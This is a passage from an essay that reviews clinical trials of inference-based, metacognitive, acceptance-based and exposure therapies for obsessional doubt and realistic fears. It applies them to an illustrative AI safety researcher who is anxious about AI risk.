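Spencer Greenberg's complaint about the advice to "consider the evidence" is therefore compatible with these trials. His example, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, was someone who worries that a friend has stopped liking her because he hasn't texted back. She lists the evidence for and against, and often feels better, presumably because she hadn't looked at it properly before. People who work on existential risk have usually looked at the evidence already, but Greenberg expects that friends who don't share their view of the risk, and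 therapists who are used to the technique, will give them the advice anyway.

We know less about why cognitive therapy works than about whether it does. If it works by correcting beliefs about responsibility, patients whose beliefs change most should improve most. Aardema reports that this link is often modest, differs from belief to belief, and tends to weaken once researchers control for general distress. He promotes a rival theory, but the finding is still a reason for a therapist to be cautious about redrawing the pie chart until Dana agrees with it. Another reason is that she could start redrawing it herself every night.

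### How inference-based therapy proceeds

Inference-based cognitive behavioural therapy (I-CBT) engages with the obsession by examining how the patient arrived at it rather than whether it is true. *Inference-based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy (I-CBT)*, a guide by Aardema, Heady and colleagues for the International OCD Foundation, describes one or two assessment sessions followed by a series of modules.

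The therapist begins by finding the doubt that everything else depends on. Many obsessions have the form "if the stove is on, the house may burn down". The patient talks mostly about the fire, although the underlying doubt is whether the stove is on. Dana talks mostly about extinction. If she works backwards from it, she may arrive at a doubt like "maybe I only thought that step was weak because I wanted it to be".

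Next they collect her reasons for taking the doubt seriously: people often deceive themselves, she felt relieved when she found the weak step, and she has been wrong about arguments before. All of this is true, and the therapist does not dispute it.

Dana then practises a second account of the same evening that includes only what she saw, did and knows. In this account, she read the step, which relied on an assumption, and wrote down why the assumption was doubtful. She isn't supposed to compare the two accounts or decide which is more likely, because that would set them competing again.

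The therapist then shows Dana where the first account went wrong. She discounted what she observed and trusted what she imagined. She also treated true general facts as evidence about her particular case, which Aardema calls misapplied relevance. For example, people do deceive themselves, but because this is true of everyone, it cannot show that Dana deceived herself about this essay. Patients may also take the anxiety a doubt causes as a sign that the doubt is correct.

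The therapy also makes use of the fact that the doubts are selective. Dana reasons well about everything else, and doesn't wonder whether she secretly wanted the bus timetable to say 8:15. Aardema thinks obsessional doubts gather around the kind of person someone most fears being, which is usually the opposite of what she values. Someone who cares a great deal about honesty is then more likely to be tormented by the idea that she is a fraud.

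In the last stage, the patient learns to act on ordinary evidence when the doubt appears. This can look exactly like ERP to an observer, because a patient in either treatment may lock her door and walk away without checking. The ERP patient tolerates the discomfort of not being sure the door is locked, while the I-CBT patient considers it locked because she saw the bolt go across.

### Doubts that rest on real evidence

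Aardema describes obsessional reasoning as constructing threat "where none exists", and says that once the error is corrected, there is no uncertainty left to tolerate. This idea of a closed question is hard to apply to AI risk, because nobody can honestly tell Dana that an AI takeover is certain not to happen.

But I-CBT is meant for doubts about the present or the recent past that arise without direct evidence, so a therapist can use it without addressing the forecast. Dana has several doubts of this kind, including whether she misled a colleague at lunch and whether she wanted the step to be weak.

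Her doubt about her salary is a borderline case. I-CBT fits well if her only reason to think she took the job for money is that people sometimes do. But if she remembers choosing the better paid of two offers, she has direct evidence that money mattered, and it would be wrong to call her doubt a confusion. She would then have an ordinary moral question, such as whether it is acceptable to be partly motivated by pay. The therapist should usually be able to tell which situation she is in by asking what she has seen or remembers that suggests the doubt is true.

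Measuring insight carries a further risk. Trials of I-CBT often rate how firmly patients believe their obsessions. A clinician who thinks fears of AI takeover are absurd could give Dana a high score for a belief that many experts share. It would be fairer to rate how firmly she believes that she needs to reread the essay.

### Trials of inference-based therapy

Aardema cites two early randomized trials in which I-CBT and standard CBT produced similar improvements. In the second, by Visser and colleagues (2015), the patients most convinced of their obsessions improved more with I-CBT. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, and a larger, nonrandomized trial later found that conviction made no difference.

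*Evaluation of Inference-Based Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (Aardema, Bouchard and colleagues, 2022) randomly assigned 111 people to I-CBT, CBT aimed at how patients interpret their thoughts, or mindfulness-based stress reduction, a meditation course. All three groups improved, and their Y-BOCS scores did not differ significantly at any point. Halfway through, more I-CBT patients than meditators were in remission.

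With about 37 people per group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least two-thirds of a standard deviation, so it could have missed a moderate difference between I-CBT and CBT in either direction. Aardema and colleagues included the meditation course as a general comparison, not as a specialized treatment for OCD, but it did about as well as the other two. Meditation may be a better treatment for OCD than they expected, or much of the improvement in every group may have come from time and regular attention.

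Wolf and colleagues (2024) ran a larger trial, in which 197 people had 20 sessions of either I-CBT or standard CBT. They aimed to show that I-CBT was non-inferior, meaning no more than 2 points worse on the Y-BOCS. The groups did not differ significantly, but the confidence interval extended beyond 2 points, so the trial failed to show non-inferiority. Patients rated I-CBT as more acceptable, but dropout rates were similar for the two treatments.

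Aardema attributes the result partly to the therapists having much more experience with CBT than with I-CBT. This is plausible, but patients looking for I-CBT will also often find a therapist who has only just learned it. The result also depends on the margin chosen. A team testing metacognitive therapy used a margin of about 3 points, so one treatment could pass and the other fail with identical results.

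Aardema also describes an unpublished trial with equally experienced therapists, in which I-CBT was non-inferior to ERP and caused less distress during treatment. Outsiders can't properly assess the trial until he publishes the details. The broadest comparison he cites is a network meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues (2026), which combines direct and indirect comparisons between treatments. It covered 68 trials with 4,019 people and found no significant differences in effectiveness or dropout among seven psychotherapies for OCD, including I-CBT.

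I-CBT is therefore a reasonable choice for someone whose doubts are mostly about her own honesty, and it doesn't require exposure. Someone whose only obsession is extinction would probably do better with a treatment that doesn't require settling whether extinction will happen.

### How metacognitive therapy proceeds

In metacognitive therapy (MCT), if Dana reports the thought "we are all going to die", the therapist asks what she did next and leaves aside whether the thought is true. Adrian Wells thinks emotional disorders persist because of a habitual way of responding to thoughts, which he calls the cognitive attentional syndrome. It includes watching for threats, going over them repeatedly, trying to control one's thoughts, and seeking relief through rituals or reassurance. Dana, for example, scans headlines on the tram, rehearses arguments in bed, tries not to think about AI at dinner,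 and asks the chatbot for reassurance at midnight.

Anwar and colleagues describe a course of 12 weekly sessions with four stages.

#### Noticing a thought without answering it

In the first two sessions, therapist and patient draw a diagram of the patient's thoughts, responses and beliefs about thinking. She tries to suppress a thought for a minute or two to see how well that works. She also learns detached mindfulness, which means noticing a thought without answering it, analysing it or pushing it away. This doesn't require long meditation or feeling calm. Therapists often begin with something harmless, such as asking the patient to let an image of a tiger come to mind and watch what it does without steering it.

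#### Postponing rumination

Sessions three to six cover the patient's beliefs about her thoughts, such as that they are dangerous or that she must respond to them. One useful experiment is to postpone rumination. When the thought comes at eleven, Dana tells herself she will deal with it for fifteen minutes at half past five the next day, and goes back to what she was doing.

Postponement differs from suppression because she lets the thought stay and only puts off working on it. At half past five she can use the fifteen minutes or skip them, and many people no longer want to use them by then. If she manages to wait even once, she has some evidence against her belief that she can't stop.

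Anwar and colleagues also used a more unusual technique called exposure and response commission, in which the patient carries out the ritual while deliberately keeping the obsession in mind. Dana would reread the essay while repeating "we are all going to die", so that rereading could no longer drive the thought away.

#### Testing whether rituals are useful

Sessions seven to nine cover beliefs about rituals, such as the belief that they are necessary or protective. Dana might believe that two hours of dread each night keep her serious about her work. To test this, she could ruminate as usual for one week, spend the next week postponing her rumination, and compare how much work she finished. One good week could easily be luck, so she should alternate for a month or more.

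This stage could particularly help people who keep themselves alarmed out of duty, because it tests beliefs like "if I stopped worrying, I would stop caring." The therapist shouldn't assume that the worrying is useless, since researchers sometimes discover that a system will fail by thinking about how it might. Dana could list every decision from the past month that came out of a night of rumination. If three of them were good, she should make time for that kind of thinking during her working day.

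#### Changing the stop signal

In the last three sessions the patient writes a plan for dealing with future thoughts, including a new stop signal. Dana could stop at a quarter to six or when she has written a decision in her notebook, instead of waiting to feel certain.

Watching for threats is harder to give up, because Dana's employer pays her to do it. She can limit it to a fixed list of sources during working hours and stop doing it on the tram.

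### A session about an AI-risk thought

In an invented fourth session, Dana says she lost most of Tuesday night to the thought that everyone will be dead in three years. The therapist asks what she did when the thought came. She says she answered it by going back to the essay. He asks what would have happened if she had left the thought alone. "I'd have lain there all night," she says. "And anyway, it might be true."

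"It might," he says. "If we knew that it was, what would reading the essay at midnight have done about it?" Dana admits it would have done nothing, but says not thinking about it feels like giving up. He writes down two beliefs for her to rate. She believes "if I stop thinking about it, I have given up" at 70% and "once I start, I can't stop" at 90%.

He asks Dana whether the thought has ever come on a night when she didn't answer it. She remembers one when her sister was staying. It came while they were making up the spare bed, and her sister was in the middle of a story, so Dana never got around to answering it. He asks what happened to the thought. She has no idea, but at breakfast she noticed it had gone.

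They practise for two minutes. Dana lets the sentence come to mind and listens to the traffic. She catches herself starting a rebuttal once and leaves it unfinished. For homework, she will postpone any night-time rumination until half past five the next day. She predicts she will manage this on one night out of seven.

A week later she has managed it on four nights. She skipped two of the appointments, got bored during the third, and used the fourth to decide to ask a colleague to review a test. Her belief that she can't stop has fallen from 90% to 60%. The therapist hasn't asked whether her estimate of the danger has changed.

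The therapist is making an argument when he asks what the rereading would have achieved, but the argument is about a habit, and Dana can test its conclusion within a week.

### Metacognitive therapy against exposure

Researchers have compared MCT with ERP in three randomized trials, two of them by the same German group. The first was a German pilot led by Julia Glombiewski, with 37 outpatients and 14 weekly sessions. Both groups improved a great deal, with no significant difference between them. The pilot's paper, *Metacognitive therapy versus exposure and response prevention for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, has the same main title as the Dutch protocol and a later German trial.

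*Metacognitive Change During Exposure and Metacognitive Therapy in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports results for patients who completed the pilot. Their average Y-BOCS scores fell from 23.8 to 12.6 with ERP and from 23.0 to 11.9 with MCT. ERP took about 19 hours of therapist time on average and MCT about 11, because exposure sessions could run long. The patients' own therapists, who knew which treatment they had given, did the scoring interviews, although an independent rater agreed with them closely. The results also make both treatments look more effective than they were, because they leave out people who quit.

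Kim Melchior and colleagues ran the second trial in the Netherlands, with 90 outpatients. To avoid mistaking a better therapist for a better treatment, they planned for every therapist to deliver both MCT and ERP, with half starting on each and all switching after two years. They predicted in the protocol that MCT would do better. *The effectiveness of metacognitive therapy in comparison to exposure and response prevention* (2023) reports moderate to large improvements in both groups that lasted for six months. It calls MCT an effective alternative, a more modest claim than the protocol's prediction.

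The third trial, *Metacognitive therapy versus exposure and response prevention for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, tested whether MCT was non-inferior to ERP. Cornelia Exner, who had also worked on the German pilot, led it. The 74 outpatients had 12 weekly sessions of one treatment or the other, and the interviewers did not know who had received which. MCT was non-inferior to ERP at the end of treatment, with a margin of about 3 points on the Y-BOCS. Six months later, Exner and colleagues could no longer confirm non-inferiority.

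The later result does not mean that patients relapsed after MCT. The trial was small for such a narrow margin. A margin of 3 points that equals 0.38 standard deviations implies a standard deviation of about 8. With 37 patients in each group, the simplest calculation gives a confidence interval that extends this far on either side of the estimate:

1.96 × 7.9 × √(2/37) ≈ 3.6 points

Two equally good treatments could easily fail a 3-point test under those conditions. Exner and colleagues used a more efficient analysis that adjusted for patients' earlier scores, so their interval was probably narrower, but not by enough to make the six-month result very informative. Patients who had MCT also reported a larger fall in anxiety, both after treatment and at follow-up. Someone like Dana, whose main complaint is dread, might care about that as much as about the Y-BOCS score.

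Two comparisons appear to favor MCT over CBT. *Metacognitive Therapy Versus Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for OCD* (Rajezi, Ansari et al., 2024), a randomized trial, found that improvements on the Y-BOCS held steady or grew slightly after MCT, while recovery rates declined after CBT. *Group Cognitive-Behavior Therapy or Group Metacognitive Therapy for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (Papageorgiou, Carlile et al., 2018) reports on an English clinic that offered group CBT for five years and then group MCT for five years. There, 64% of the 125 CBT patients responded, compared with 86% of the 95 MCT patients.

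The clinic's 22-point difference is the most impressive result in favour of MCT, but also one of the least reliable. Patients were not randomized, and they rated their own symptoms. The same two people led all the groups, so they had five more years of experience by the time they finished offering MCT. Wells also co-wrote the paper.

MCT and ERP may do equally well partly because they overlap. Therapists in both get the patient to stop performing rituals, which is called response prevention in ERP and an experiment in MCT. In Glombiewski's pilot, beliefs about rituals and stop signals changed about as much with ERP as with MCT, and only thought-action fusion fell more with MCT.

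ERP has much more evidence behind it, and Veloso and Pereira still describe the evidence for MCT and similar newer therapies as preliminary. If Dana can find a good ERP therapist and is willing to do the exercises, she has no strong reason to prefer MCT. If she refuses exposure, or can get MCT months sooner, these trials suggest she would lose little by starting with it.

### The trial in Pakistan

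Anwar and colleagues tested MCT against usual care at two outpatient clinics in Islamabad. Their 76 patients were more severely ill than those in the pilot, with an average Y-BOCS score of 31. Usual care was a tougher comparison than a waiting list, because the researchers also offered patients in that group 12 weekly sessions. These included education about OCD, supportive counselling and help with stress, but no exposure or metacognitive techniques.

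| | MCT | Usual care | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-BOCS after treatment | 25.2 | 29.2 | 4.0 |
| Y-BOCS six months later | 21.2 | 28.2 | 6.9 |
| Responded after treatment | 7 of 38 | 0 of 38 | 18 percentage points |
| Responded six months later | 13 of 38 | 6 of 38 | 18 percentage points |

The differences in Y-BOCS scores were statistically significant, and the gap grew after the sessions ended. But nobody in either group reached remission, and the average MCT patient still had moderate OCD six months later. At follow-up, the difference in response rates could have been due to chance.

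Only 48 of the 76 patients completed the follow-up interview, so the follow-up figures rely partly on statistical estimates of missing scores. Two psychologists delivered all the MCT and two others delivered all the usual care, so a difference in the therapists' skill could have produced similar results. The researchers made no recordings that outsiders could check, and registered the trial publicly only after it ended.

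Beliefs about thinking changed more with MCT than with usual care, but these changes did not account for patients' later improvement. A therapist can reasonably keep using postponement and detached mindfulness without being sure that Wells's explanation of them is right. It would help to know which parts of the package matter. None of these trials separately tested postponement, the part a person could most easily try alone.

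### Treatments for worry and depressive rumination

Carla, who worries about her mother's health and the rent as well as AI, has a stronger reason to consider MCT. For generalized anxiety disorder, the treatment focuses on the beliefs that worry is uncontrollable and harmful, which can make people worry about worrying. Nordahl and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 81 adults with the disorder to MCT, CBT or a waiting list. After treatment, 65% of the MCT patients had recovered, compared with 38% of the CBT patients, a large difference between two active treatments. Wells was one of the researchers, so replication by a team with no stake in MCT would make the result more convincing.

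The psychologist Edward Watkins developed rumination-focused CBT for people who mostly ruminate about themselves and become depressed. It treats rumination as a habit that certain situations trigger. Patients learn to notice the trigger and replace abstract questions, such as "why am I like this?", with concrete ones about what happened and what to do next. Watkins and colleagues (2011) tested it in 42 patients who were still depressed despite medication. Of those who received it alongside usual care, 62% reached remission, compared with 21% of those who received usual care alone. The trial was small, and its patients had depression rather than OCD.

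The method would need some adjustment for Dana. "What exactly was I thinking when I signed the contract?" is a concrete question, but she could spend every night on it. "What will I work on first tomorrow?" is safer, because she can answer it in a minute and then has nothing left to review.

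## Trials of acceptance-based therapy and of treatment for realistic fears

A therapist who uses acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) would also ask Dana what she will do tomorrow, but would want her answer to come from what she values. The therapist aims to increase her psychological flexibility, meaning her ability to do what matters to her while afraid, rather than to reduce her fear. Her fear may well fall too, as symptoms usually did in the trials, but she can start without waiting for that.

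### Six skills

Lee, Ong and colleagues, in *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for a Case of Scrupulosity-Related Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, divide psychological flexibility into six processes, which a person can practise as skills:

| Process | In plain words | For Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Letting a thought or feeling be there without fighting it | She goes to dinner with the dread still in her stomach |
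| Defusion | Seeing a thought as a thought and not as the thing it describes | "I'm having the thought that I'm a fraud" |
| Present-moment awareness | Paying attention to what is happening now | She hears the question her colleague has just asked |
| Self-as-context | Holding stories about oneself lightly | "I'm the one who did too little" is one story about her among many |
| Values | Directions in life that a person chooses for herself | Doing careful work, being a good sister |
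| Committed action | Acting on those values | She finishes the test plan and calls her sister |

Lee and colleagues illustrate the treatment with Terry, a fictional client based on several real ones. He is a devout Christian who has unwanted sexual thoughts and considers them sins. He prays and studies scripture to get rid of the thoughts, and asks his family whether he has done anything inappropriate.

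Before teaching Terry any of the skills, the therapist goes through everything he has tried, asking whether it helped in the short term, whether it helped in the long term, and what he gave up for it. Therapists call this creative hopelessness. Dana's list would include rereading the essay, which helps for ten minutes, and canceling evenings off, which helps until the next one. After a year of both, the thought comes as often as ever and she has seen much less of her friends. The name could be misread in AI safety, because the hopelessness is about her methods of controlling the thought, not the future of humanity.

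Therapists often say "willingness" instead of "acceptance", which clients can mistake for approval or resignation. Dana can be willing to feel dread without being resigned to a catastrophe.

ACT can include exposure, but the therapist runs it differently from standard ERP. Terry commits to staying with a feared thought for a set time, such as twenty minutes, however hard it gets, and he never rates his distress. This shifts his attention from how he feels to what he is doing.

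### Two exercises on one thought

Suppose the thought "we are all going to die and I did too little" keeps Dana awake. It combines a prediction, which may be right, with a judgment about herself.

#### Treating the thought as a thought

Dana says the thought aloud as it comes to her: "We are all going to die and I did too little." She repeats it with "I'm having the thought that" in front, and then with "I notice that I'm having the thought that" in front. The forecast is as likely as it was before, but she is now describing something happening in her head at that moment rather than making a claim that seems to need an answer.

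Next she closes her eyes and pictures a stream with leaves floating on it. She puts each thought on a leaf as it arrives, including "this is silly" and "I should be working". After a minute she notices that she is trying to hurry the leaf with the worst thought downstream. Hurrying it is a way of suppressing the thought, so she lets the leaf float at its own speed. If it gets stuck in front of her, she lets it stay.

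For thoughts that come while she is busy, she can use another image from Terry's treatment, in which the client drives a bus and his thoughts are passengers. They can shout directions at him, but he doesn't have to follow them.

ACT therapists sometimes also have a client repeat a word until it loses its meaning. A therapist should be careful about this with someone like Dana, because repeating words made Giele's patients feel a dreamlike uncertainty.

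Defusion can be used on a thought that may be true, and a therapist who dismisses it as "just a thought" is making a mistake. Someone can notice "I'm having the thought that the building is on fire" during a real fire, and anyone who smells smoke should leave. Defusion only gives Dana time to ask whether the thought calls for something she can do now, which it almost never does at twenty to twelve.

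#### Choosing an action from a value

In the second exercise, Dana starts by naming a value. Her first attempt, "preventing extinction", is a goal, and one she can't reach alone or ever mark as finished. A value is a direction she can act on any day, such as doing careful work that protects people.

The therapist then checks whether the value is Dana's own. Lee and colleagues worried that some of Terry's values were really ways of pleasing his family and his church, because he talked about what he "should" do. The therapist might ask Dana whether she would still want to work carefully if nobody ever found out, and Dana would say yes.

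Next she picks one action small enough to finish and sets a time for it. Tomorrow from nine until half past ten, she will write down what would count as a failure in one safety test. She also values being a good sister, so she will call her sister at seven.

Before they finish, the therapist asks Dana whether she would still do these things if the thought stayed just as strong. The question matters most for scrupulous clients because they could easily turn a valued action into another ritual. If Dana would work late only to quiet the thought, it is still controlling what she does, but if she would write the failure criteria anyway, she can do so with the thought present. At seven she will probably think that calling her sister is a waste of time, and she calls with the thought still there.

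### ACT against relaxation and exposure

*A randomized clinical trial of acceptance and commitment therapy* (Twohig, Hayes and colleagues, 2010) compared ACT with relaxation training in 79 adults with OCD. Each treatment took eight weekly sessions, and the ACT sessions included no exposure exercises. Average OCD severity on the Y-BOCS fell from 24.2 to 12.8 with ACT and from 25.4 to 18.7 with relaxation. Depending on how responses were counted, 46 to 56% of ACT patients responded, compared with 13 to 18% of relaxation patients. The ACT patients had kept their gains three months later.

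The two groups finished 5.9 points apart, the same advantage that Reid and colleagues found for ERP over relaxation and similar treatments. This doesn't show that ACT and ERP are equally good, because the trials had different participants, but it is a respectable result for eight hours of therapy. Few patients dropped out, including one in ten of those in ACT.

In *Adding acceptance and commitment therapy to exposure and response prevention*, Twohig, Abramowitz and colleagues (2018) tested whether ACT would make ERP easier to bear. They gave 58 adults 16 two-hour sessions of either ordinary ERP or ERP within an ACT framework. Patients in ordinary ERP tracked their anxiety and watched it fall, while those in the combined treatment tracked their willingness to feel anxious, practised the leaves-on-a-stream exercise during exposures, and chose homework that served their values. Raters who watched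 recordings could tell the two treatments apart every time.

The patients did equally well in both treatments. Average scores fell from 25.3 to 11.4 with ERP and from 24.6 to 11.2 with the combination, and about 17% of each group dropped out. The researchers had predicted that patients would find the combination more acceptable and do more of the exercises, but they did neither. Patients in both groups attempted most of the exposures they were given.

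With 28 people in one group and 30 in the other, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, so adding ACT may still have a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely. Dana has no reason to turn down a good ERP therapist just because he never mentions values.

*Changes in psychological flexibility during acceptance and commitment therapy* (Twohig, Plumb Vilardaga and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the 2010 data and found that changes in flexibility predicted changes in OCD better than the reverse, as ACT's theory would lead us to expect. But in the 2018 trial, flexibility and obsessional beliefs both changed about as much with ERP alone as with ACT and ERP combined. Perhaps people become more flexible by repeatedly facing a fear without performing the ritual, with or without ACT.

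### The Danish trial

The largest of these comparisons took place at two public clinics in and around Copenhagen, where researchers randomly assigned 176 adults to group ACT or to group CBT with ERP. Many had already tried treatment elsewhere without enough success. Each course had two individual sessions and 14 group sessions of two and a half hours, usually with four or five patients and two therapists. The main results came out in 2025, and ACT was non-inferior in reducing OCD symptoms. In a further analysis published in November 2026, Nielsen and colleagues give the average Y-BOCS scores:

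| | ACT | CBT with ERP |
|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| After treatment | 16.3 | 16.9 |
| Six months later | 14.2 | 14.7 |
| Twelve months later | 13.4 | 14.7 |

The same therapists delivered both treatments. All had experience with ERP but only three days of ACT training before the trial. If this affected the results, it probably put ACT at a disadvantage, so the result is encouraging for anyone whose local therapist has only recently learned ACT.

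The trial had no untreated group, so some of the improvement in both columns may have come from time and attention. A lot of data was also missing by the end, and the researchers did not record what other treatment people received during the follow-up year.

In the 2026 paper, sleep, emotion regulation, fear of anxious sensations and psychological flexibility all improved by similar amounts in the two groups. Sleep had hardly changed at the end of treatment but was somewhat better six months later, so someone like Dana might finish treatment still sleeping badly and improve afterwards.

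Nielsen and colleagues suggest that ACT may also be non-inferior on these four measures, but the evidence is weak. When they compared the groups at each assessment, ACT met the non-inferiority margin on only two measures, and only before treatment began.

The Danish ACT course also included exposure exercises, which patients chose to fit their values. The 2010 trial is therefore more relevant to someone who wants to avoid exposure altogether, since its patients improved without any in their sessions.

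### What the pooled evidence adds

Smaller trials have had similar results. *A Preliminary Examination of Acceptance and Commitment Therapy (ACT)*, a trial in Iran, assigned 40 adults already taking an SSRI to add ACT, add ERP or continue with the drug alone. According to Veloso and Pereira, both additions worked better than the drug alone, and OCD symptoms did not differ between the ACT and ERP groups.

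Soondrum, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Applicability of Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, pooled eight studies with 366 participants and found a very large average effect of 1.19 in favour of ACT. Results varied so much between studies that this average means little. The effect was larger against active treatments (1.38) than against inactive conditions such as waiting lists (0.70), where it was not statistically significant. Effects are usually larger against inactive conditions. Veloso and Pereira's review describes ACT as especially effective against inactive controls, which doesn't match these figures.

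ACT appears to work better than relaxation training. Direct comparisons have not found it worse than ERP, though ERP has been tested in far more trials.

### Scrupulosity

The study most relevant to Dana's guilt, *Acceptance and commitment therapy as a treatment for scrupulosity* (Dehlin, Morrison and Twohig, 2013), tested eight sessions of ACT without in-session exposure in only five adults. The participants kept daily counts of their compulsions and of the valued activities they had avoided.

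| Daily average | Before | After | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsions | 25.0 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Valued activities avoided | 6.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The researchers used a multiple baseline design rather than a control group. Participants recorded their behaviour for different lengths of time before starting treatment. If each person improves only when their own treatment starts, coincidence is a less likely explanation. But five people are too few to show how often ACT works for scrupulosity, and the participants knew what the therapist hoped to see in their diaries.

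The researchers also measured the strength of their patients' religious faith, because religious patients often fear that treatment will weaken it. Faith scores were 4% lower after treatment and 7% lower three months later, while compulsions had fallen by 83%. In so small a group, a 7% drop could easily be noise, but it could also be a real loss, and some believers would not accept even a small one. Still, the patients kept most of their faith while giving up most of their rituals. A scrupulous safety researcher would want roughly the same result, with far fewer compulsions and most of her commitment to her work intact.

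### Fear of cancer recurrence

Unlike most patients in OCD trials, people who have had cancer fear something that may well happen, and their doctors can't honestly promise that it won't. *Study protocol of the SWORD-study* (van de Wal, Gielissen and colleagues, 2015) reports that more than a third of cancer survivors have a high fear of recurrence. Some check their bodies for lumps every day, and others avoid their scans.

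ConquerFear is an Australian treatment for fear of cancer recurrence that combines methods from MCT and ACT. *Conquer fear* (Butow, Bell and colleagues, 2013) sets out the plan for testing it. Survivors learn to notice a worry without engaging with it, and examine their beliefs about worrying. They also clarify their values and set goals based on them. The therapist doesn't tell them that the cancer won't come back, but the treatment does cover sensible monitoring, meaning which symptoms to look for, how often to look, and when to call a doctor.

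The trial, whose results were published in 2017, included 222 survivors of breast cancer, colorectal cancer or melanoma who had finished treatment, had no sign of disease and scored high on fear of recurrence. The researchers assigned 121 of them to ConquerFear and 101 to relaxation training. Both groups were offered five sessions over about ten weeks. Fear fell more with ConquerFear, and the difference in total fear scores was still statistically significant three and six months later, though the difference in severity scores was no longer significant at six months. General anxiety and quality of life also improved more with ConquerFear immediately after treatment.

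This is probably the best evidence that therapy can reduce a realistic fear without disputing the danger. Relaxation training was a demanding comparison. The survivors' medical prospects presumably stayed the same, so a better prognosis can't explain why one group became less afraid.

Other trials in cancer survivors also found benefits, though mostly modest ones. In the SWORD trial of combined online and face-to-face CBT, 29% of the 45 survivors who received the therapy improved by a clinically significant amount, compared with none of the 43 who received ordinary care. *Metacognitive Therapy for Emotional Distress in Adult Cancer Survivors* (Fisher, Byrne and Salmon, 2017) reports that fear of recurrence and rumination fell in four distressed survivors after six hours of MCT. The study had no control group, so it shows little more than that MCT is worth testing.

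Tauber and colleagues (2019) pooled 23 controlled trials of psychological treatments for fear of cancer recurrence. The average effect size was 0.33 after treatment and 0.28 at follow-up. Treatments that aim to change how people relate to their thoughts, such as ACT and MCT, had an effect size of 0.42, compared with 0.24 for traditional CBT, which focuses more on the content of the thoughts. This is indirect support for not disputing a researcher's forecast, because the two kinds of treatment were mostly tested in different trials.

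An effect of 0.33 means that the average treated survivor ends up less afraid than about 63% of untreated ones, compared with 50% if treatment had no effect. The average patient given ERP does better than about 87% of those given relaxation or similar treatments. Realistic fears may be harder to reduce than unrealistic ones, but the cancer treatments were often much shorter, and some trials admitted people whose fear was already mild and could not fall much. Treatment also should not remove all fear, since a survivor who felt none might skip her scans.

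Therapist support also seems to matter. Lyhne, Smith and colleagues (2020) planned a therapist-guided online version of ConquerFear in *Study protocol*, partly because self-guided versions had shown limited efficacy.

### Climate distress

In some ways, climate change resembles AI risk more closely than cancer recurrence does. It threatens everyone, one person can affect it only slightly, and many people feel a moral duty to act. But far fewer trials have tested treatments for climate distress than for fear of cancer recurrence.

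In a Swedish pilot trial, Lindhe and colleagues (2023) assigned 60 people who were distressed about climate change to an eight-week online CBT course or a waiting list. Depression, stress and climate distress fell more in people who took the course. This suggests that treatment can reduce such distress even while climate change remains unsolved. But a waiting list is a weak comparison, and with 30 people in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The results justify larger trials, preferably with relaxation training as the comparison.

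### What carries over to AI risk

The cancer trials show that a therapist can make a patient's fear less disabling without believing that the danger is small or persuading the patient that it is, which resolves one doubt about treating Dana.

These trials don't show how to treat someone whose job is to reduce the danger she fears. A cancer survivor who goes to her check-ups and takes her tablets has done most of what she can about recurrence. Her doctor can tell her how often to examine herself, and she can regard any further checking as excessive. Dana could always do more, and nobody can give her a schedule with the same authority. "Accept what you can't control" is reasonable advice for the survivor but too crude for Dana, whose control varies. She has almost no influence over whether humanity survives, some over whether a particular test catches a dangerous behaviour, and complete control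 over whether she starts on that test at nine. She can't act on any of these while she is in bed at one in the morning.

An oncologist can also tell a survivor how often the disease came back in thousands of similar patients. There are no such records for AI, and experts' estimates of the risk range from negligible to more than 50%. Dana therefore faces more uncertainty than most cancer survivors, which matters if her main trouble is that she can't bear it. The survivor may also take comfort in the thought that her children will outlive her, which someone who fears extinction cannot do.

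Another gap is that ConquerFear targets fear, not guilt. Some survivors blame themselves for having smoked, but few believe that taking an evening off will cause strangers to die. The closest evidence on guilt about taking time off is still the study of five patients with scrupulosity.

The cancer trials make it likely that Dana could become less afraid without changing her estimate of the risk. The size of the reduction is a guess, and the modest effects in cancer survivors are a better basis for it than the large effects in people who are afraid to touch doorknobs.

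### Whether relief reduces effort

Some researchers will be reluctant to try any of this because they think fear and guilt are what make them work. Luisa Rodriguez told 80,000 Hours listeners that she finds this idea very "sticky", even though she knows constant alarm is probably bad for her work.

Some evidence supports her. Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) surveyed 12,246 people in 32 countries and found that those who were more anxious about the climate were also more likely to do things like saving energy. This link was statistically significant in 24 countries. The link between anxiety and environmental activism, which is more like AI safety work than saving energy is, was significant in only 12. Clayton and Karazsia (2020), who developed a climate anxiety questionnaire in the United States, found that climate anxiety was related to people's emotional responses to climate change but not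 to what they did about it.

These surveys can't show what would happen if an anxious person got treatment. People who care a lot about the climate may be both more anxious and more active, in which case reducing their anxiety would not make them care or do less. Trials could test this by measuring what people do before and after treatment. The closest measurement is the scrupulous patients' daily count of avoided activities, which fell from 6.0 to 0.5. At least in the areas they had been avoiding, these five people did more of what they valued after giving up most of their rituals. But the study did not measure work output, and going back to church or to see friends is not the same as doing good research.

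Greenberg accepts that self-punishment can produce results. He borrows a distinction from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast, between "dirty fuel", such as harshness toward oneself, and "clean fuel", such as interest or the company of a good collaborator. Many high achievers rely on dirty fuel, but it does a lot of psychological harm and may not last. About half of the respondents to Greenberg's survey said their psychological difficulties hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, so leaving those difficulties unaddressed can also limit what people achieve.

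He doesn't recommend switching all at once, because people are understandably afraid to drop the only method that has ever worked for them. Dana could start with something minor, such as writing one routine report with a colleague she likes, without first telling herself that lives depend on it. She could then see whether the report is late or worse than usual. If it isn't, she can try the same with something more important.

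ACT could also reduce a researcher's effort because the client chooses the values. She may decide that she wants to see more of her children, or that she never liked the work and stayed out of guilt, and she might then cut her hours or leave the field. An employer who pays for therapy should accept this in advance, because a therapist who steered clients back to work would no longer be doing ACT. The trials don't show how often people make such decisions, or how many others stay in a job they would otherwise have quit from exhaustion.

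### Whether relief dulls judgement

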